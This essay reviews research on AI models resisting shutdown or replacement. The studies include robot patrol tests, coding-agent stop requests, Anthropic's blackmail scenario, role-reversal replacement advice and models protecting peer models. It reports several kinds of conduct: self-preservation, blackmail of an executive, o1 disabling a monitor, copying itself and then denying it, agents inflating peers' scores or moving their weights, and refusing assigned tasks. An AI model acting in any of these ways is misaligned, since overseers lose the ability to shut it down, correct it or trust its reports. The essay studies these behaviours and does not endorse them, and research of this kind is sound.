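In Palisade Research's later study, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog and had to patrol a room. Pressing a large red button would shut the robot down on its next action. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, doing so in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

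Ten physical trials are too few for a precise estimate, since 3 out of 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A patrol also has no natural end, so the test could not show whether the model would accept shutdown once its work was done.

### Were the instructions ambiguous?

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team ran each version 1,000 times and counted a model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. If the model tried to submit its answers first, that counted as a failure, so most failures were much milder than sabotage.

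| What the model knew | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| The next request would shut it down | 7% |
| The user had also asked it to allow shutdown | 84% |
| The user had also ranked shutdown above all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it after the machine was wiped | 100% |
| The shutdown request came after it had finished the task, with no special instruction | 100% |

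OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 trials each. If a model never fails in 500 trials, its true failure rate is probably below about 0.6%. For 1,000 trials, the limit is 0.3%.

The best evidence about the cause comes from the version of the test in which the task was already finished. Shutdown still ended the model's operation, but the resistance disappeared once there was no work left to protect. If a strong desire to survive for its own sake had caused the resistance, it should have continued.

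The team threatened to wipe and replace the model only when it also gave its clearest instruction, which had already reduced resistance to zero. The result shows that the threat didn't override a clear instruction, but not whether it would have affected resistance when the instructions left the model more choice. Palisade's finding about models that would never run again suggests that it might have.

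When the Google DeepMind team tried both its own wording and Palisade's in the same environment, Palisade's was still less effective. The team concluded that the models might have a mild preference for survival, but that behaviour in this environment was too sensitive to wording for them to measure it.

In the discussion under the post, a reader objected to the word "ambiguity". He argued that a model may correctly infer that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, but give even more weight to following an explicit instruction. A clear instruction would then outweigh this reasoning without removing it. One of the researchers replied that the results showed at most a narrow kind of self-preservation, tied to one assigned task, and provided no evidence of a general tendency that persists across tasks. The reader thought the danger did not depend on a general tendency, because a model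 could reach the same conclusion separately in each new task.

They agree about what happened but disagree about whether developers can keep listing the things an agent must not do to complete its task. An instruction about shutdown worked in this experiment, but the team does not claim that the same wording would work elsewhere.

### Requests to stop during ordinary coding work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) used a more ordinary situation than maths problems with a sudden shutdown warning, inserting stop requests into recordings of coding agents at work. The researchers took 50 recordings each from SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' conversations with coding agents). They tested seven models with six wordings of the request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

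Agents could use a digital signature to check whether a shutdown request came from their real operator. With this check available, they failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The researchers also ran smaller tests without the check, and others in which they hid a false shutdown request in a file the agent was reading. An agent should ignore such a request because anybody might have planted it.

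The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
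| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Caution about forged messages explains Claude Fable 5's behavior better than self-preservation does. When it couldn't verify who sent a shutdown request, it ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests and almost all of the planted ones. When it could verify the sender, it always stopped on these tasks. The versions that allowed verification also named a trusted operator and gave the agent a standard way to stop, so those changes may explain part of the improvement.

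Distrust doesn't explain every refusal, however. On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures to stop came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. In a test on SWE-bench, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked for a postponement because it had not submitted its finished work.

Biyani and colleagues had another model classify the reasons agents gave for not stopping. Putting the task first accounted for 12% to 26% of failures to stop, depending on the collection, being nearly finished for 5% to 14%, and doubts about the request for 8% to 39%. None of the named categories concerned survival, so any such reasons would fall under "other", which made up 8% to 17%. When Kimi was told that it had used 95% of its computing budget and should stop, it treated this as a reason to hurry and apply its fix.

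These are only stated reasons, and in about half of the SWE-bench cases the agent gave none, so it is also useful to look at when agents failed to stop. In all three collections, they failed to stop least often when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task. This fits a habit of finishing tasks, because there was no longer any point in finishing. But a survival drive would also predict a low rate, because the cancellation message didn't mention ending the agent's own process.

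A better comparison is between a request to stop working and a request to "terminate this instance". If models resisted mainly to survive, they should resist the termination request more. That request was among the most resisted on Terminal-Bench, at 6.4%, but on SWE-chat models resisted the plain request to stop working most, at 2.7%. The results therefore show no consistent reaction to the threat of termination.

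The effect of progress on the task was also mixed. On SWE-bench, failures to stop rose from 0.3% near the beginning of the recordings to 1.2% near the end, as would be expected if the agent wanted credit for nearly completed work. On Terminal-Bench, they peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end, while on SWE-chat they barely changed. Position in a recording only roughly indicates how much work remains.

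All these tests used software agents, and they measured only how the agents responded after receiving a shutdown request. An agent that persuaded its operator never to request a shutdown would have counted as fully compliant.

### Blackmail to avoid replacement

Chin describes Anthropic's blackmail scenario, in which researchers gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down that day and that he was having an affair. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the model to achieve its goal. *Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. An instruction not to blackmail anyone made the behaviour less common but did not eliminate it.

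Anthropic also tried a version in which the model had no explicit goal and its replacement would share its aims. Most models still used blackmail. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it, while others directly cited the importance of self-preservation.

This is a problem for the view that models resist shutdown only to finish their work, but the alternative is less clear. A model that valued its own survival would behave this way, and so would a model imitating a thriller in which a cornered character discovers a secret. The researchers suspected a combination of causes, including the models' distrust of the set-up.

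Later research from Google DeepMind found a larger role for the assigned goal. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that the company traced earlier findings of blackmail and similar behaviour largely to prompts that stressed the goal's importance. Without such language, the risk fell to almost nothing. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Anthropic's version without a goal, unless the models or scenarios differed in relevant ways.

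In 2024, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that emphasis had a similar effect on OpenAI's o1. The model tried to disable a system that monitored it in about 5% of tests when its goal was strongly worded, and in less than 1% when it was not. In about 2% of another set of tests, o1 found out that a new model would replace it and tried to copy itself. When researchers asked o1 about its actions afterwards, it denied them or gave a different explanation in 99% of cases, so a model's own account is poor evidence of why it resisted.

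Chin reports that more recent Claude models never or almost never resort to blackmail in Anthropic's original test. He warns that the motive behind blackmail could reappear in other behaviour, and notes that Anthropic has since seen models secretly tamper with code, help with fraud and alter transcripts. But these examples have no obvious connection to avoiding shutdown, so they are weak evidence of a shared survival motive.

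Neither the improvement nor the reduction that Kutasov and colleagues achieved shows what caused the blackmail. A well-known scenario can also end up in later training data, so a new model may recognise the test.

### The same decision from both sides

A model that advises against its own replacement may have good reasons, since changing systems costs money and can go wrong. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* accounts for this by comparing the advice a model gives in the role of the current system with the advice it gives in the role of the replacement. The replacement system performs slightly better on average.

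In this test, a case counts as self-preservation if the model recommends keeping the old system when it is the old system, but recommends the new one when the roles are reversed. Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models did this more than 40% of the time. The rate was 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Biased models cited switching costs and operational risks when they were the old system, but dismissed these concerns as minor when they were the replacement.

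To test whether the models were simply arguing for whichever product they represented, the researchers also asked each one to judge the two systems as an outsider. Each model's advice as an outsider consistently matched its advice as the replacement but often differed from its advice as the system in use, especially among the most biased models. The threat of removal therefore seems to distort a model's judgement more than representing a product does.

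Adding text to the prompt also changed the rates. The table shows the rates for two versions of Qwen3-30B, one trained to follow instructions and one trained for longer reasoning.

| Added to the prompt | Instruct version | Thinking version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will answer too | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
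| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| The model should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Both versions resisted less when the new system was a continuation of the old one. Hao and Ho similarly found that a model's idea of its own identity affected which replacements it would approve. But the thinking version's baseline rate had a standard deviation of almost 15 percentage points between runs, so some of the changes in its rate could be due to chance.

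The researchers also gave models their real names and real benchmark results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27%. A model trying to preserve its own weights would have as much reason to resist a newer Gemini as a Claude. Loyalty to a product family explains the difference better, although the model might also have learned to speak well of its developer.

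Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by almost any challenger, including some with worse results. Its low bias score may therefore reflect a habit of deferring rather than sound judgement. The models also could not act on their recommendations, so the study shows how their advice changed but not whether they would interfere with a replacement.

### When models protect other models

Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues tested whether models would protect one another. Kahn reports that the researchers gave an AI agent at a fictional company a job such as grading another model or managing the server that stored its weights. If the agent did the job properly, the other model would be shut down. Nobody asked the agent to prevent the shutdown, and Song said the prompts did not stress the importance of completing the task.

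All seven models in the study sometimes protected another model, for example by inflating its scores. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash blocked the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro moved another model's weights to a different server in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead tended to refuse openly. It called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

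These agents protected the other model by doing their own tasks badly or refusing to do them. A habit of completing tasks would predict the opposite, so it can't be the only cause of resistance to shutdown.

An individual survival drive doesn't predict this result either, since the agent itself was not in danger. But the result doesn't rule out such a drive, because a model could tend to protect both others and itself, as people do.

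The researchers also threatened the agent itself with shutdown. On average, Gemini 3 Pro blocked its own shutdown 1% of the time when alone and 31% of the time when another model was present. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner" if Flash were shut down. If this reasoning affected what the models did, much of the apparent self-preservation was meant to help the peer. The 1% rate would then better indicate how much Gemini 3 Pro valued its own survival in that setting.

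Kahn's account emphasises the models' history with each other. Agents protected trusted partners most, but sometimes protected models that had been uncooperative. This looks more like human friendship than kinship, as one would expect if the models had learned it from human writing. A model that identified with its family of models might instead protect copies of itself more than a rival company's models, much as animals help their relatives.

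The researchers do not know the cause. In Fortune (2026), they suggest that models may have copied the human instinct to protect others, or may have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". Models could have acquired that aversion by overgeneralizing safety training against harming people. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic also says it will try to preserve the weights of retired models, which could suggest to Claude that deletion is a harm.

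Researchers could try to separate these explanations by replacing the threatened model with a human employee who might lose their job. If agents protected the employee just as often, a general aversion to harm would be the more likely explanation. Song said her team had not yet tested this.

Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart and colleagues, including researchers at Oxford, found similar behaviour. AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026) reports that agents told to monitor another system and switch it off if necessary tried to prevent its shutdown in 38.3% of cases. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* instead describes agents sabotaging their own shutdown, so it is unclear how much of the figure reflects protection of others.

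ZUERST!'s *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre Abschaltung* (2026) gives the fullest description of the conditions, but it is an article in a partisan German magazine and needs some caution. It reports that the agents had no task that shutdown would have interrupted. They interfered more often when more agents were involved and when the shutdown was more final, and less often when the researchers forbade interference or presented shutdown as routine.

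If this account is accurate, unfinished work again does not explain the behaviour. Both a survival drive and imitation could explain why finality mattered. The effect of describing the shutdown as routine favours imitation, because the description changes the story without making the shutdown any less real. One agent compared shutting down another to murder if it meant losing data tied to the other's memory or identity. The researchers regard such reactions as learned behaviour, not signs of consciousness.

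i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, documented agents giving up their own chances of completing a task to help their group. These agents were not facing shutdown, but their behaviour is another reason to doubt that a simple drive to finish the assigned task fully explains how agents behave.

### Do models recognise the tests?

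A model may resist shutdown more or less if it treats the situation as a test. Google DeepMind had a model read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the trials where it failed to comply. In 33% of these, Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Among the smaller number of failures after the user had asked it to allow shutdown, the figure was 89%. Some of the resistance may therefore have been an attempt to solve a puzzle.

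Suspicion had the opposite effect on Claude in the blackmail scenario. According to Chin, Claude was much more likely to blackmail the executive when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B also showed less bias when the prompt described the situation as an evaluation. So researchers can't correct for test recognition by assuming that measured rates are all too low or all too high.

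To gauge how obvious their tests were, Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each conversation came from an evaluation. With the shutdown request included, the average was about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat. Conversations from real use averaged 0.81, so the two models rated the SWE-chat tests as no more likely to be evaluations than real conversations.

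In that more realistic setting, four of the seven models never failed to stop. Qwen failed to stop 6.1% of the time, and Kimi and DeepSeek less than 2%. This is the best evidence so far that current coding agents seldom resist a clear, verifiable request to stop. It doesn't show how they would respond to permanent deletion, which none of the six requests mentioned.

Less dramatic scenarios generally seem to produce less resistance. *The Law of Stop* cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations in which resisting shutdown was among the least common kinds of misalignment, at roughly 16%. That is well below the rates in scenarios that researchers designed to pressure models.

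Even in the realistic settings of the two benchmarks, most agents that failed to stop just issued their next command, without formally refusing or asking for a delay. The researchers blocked these commands, so the tests recorded what an agent attempted but not what it would have achieved. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found agents that agreed to comply and then didn't.

### Do differences between developers point to selection?

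Resistance to shutdown varies widely between different developers' models. In Palisade's early tests, o3 interfered with shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when not instructed to allow it, while Claude and Gemini models nearly always complied. Resistance also varies between releases from the same developer. In the role-reversal test, the self-preservation rate was 20.3% for GPT-5.1 and 61.3% for GPT-5.2.

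Selection between models would produce differences like these, but so would different training data, reward functions or safety training. A jump of 41 percentage points between neighbouring releases looks more like the result of a change in training than the gradual spread of a trait. Resistance can also fall quickly, as it did in blackmail tests of Claude after Anthropic changed the model's training.

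Researchers looking for evidence of selection would need to test the versions that developers rejected as well as those they released. If the released versions consistently resisted shutdown more than rejected versions from the same training runs, the developers' choices would be favouring resistance, whether or not they intended it. Published shutdown tests cover almost exclusively released models, so they can't show how the rejected versions behaved.
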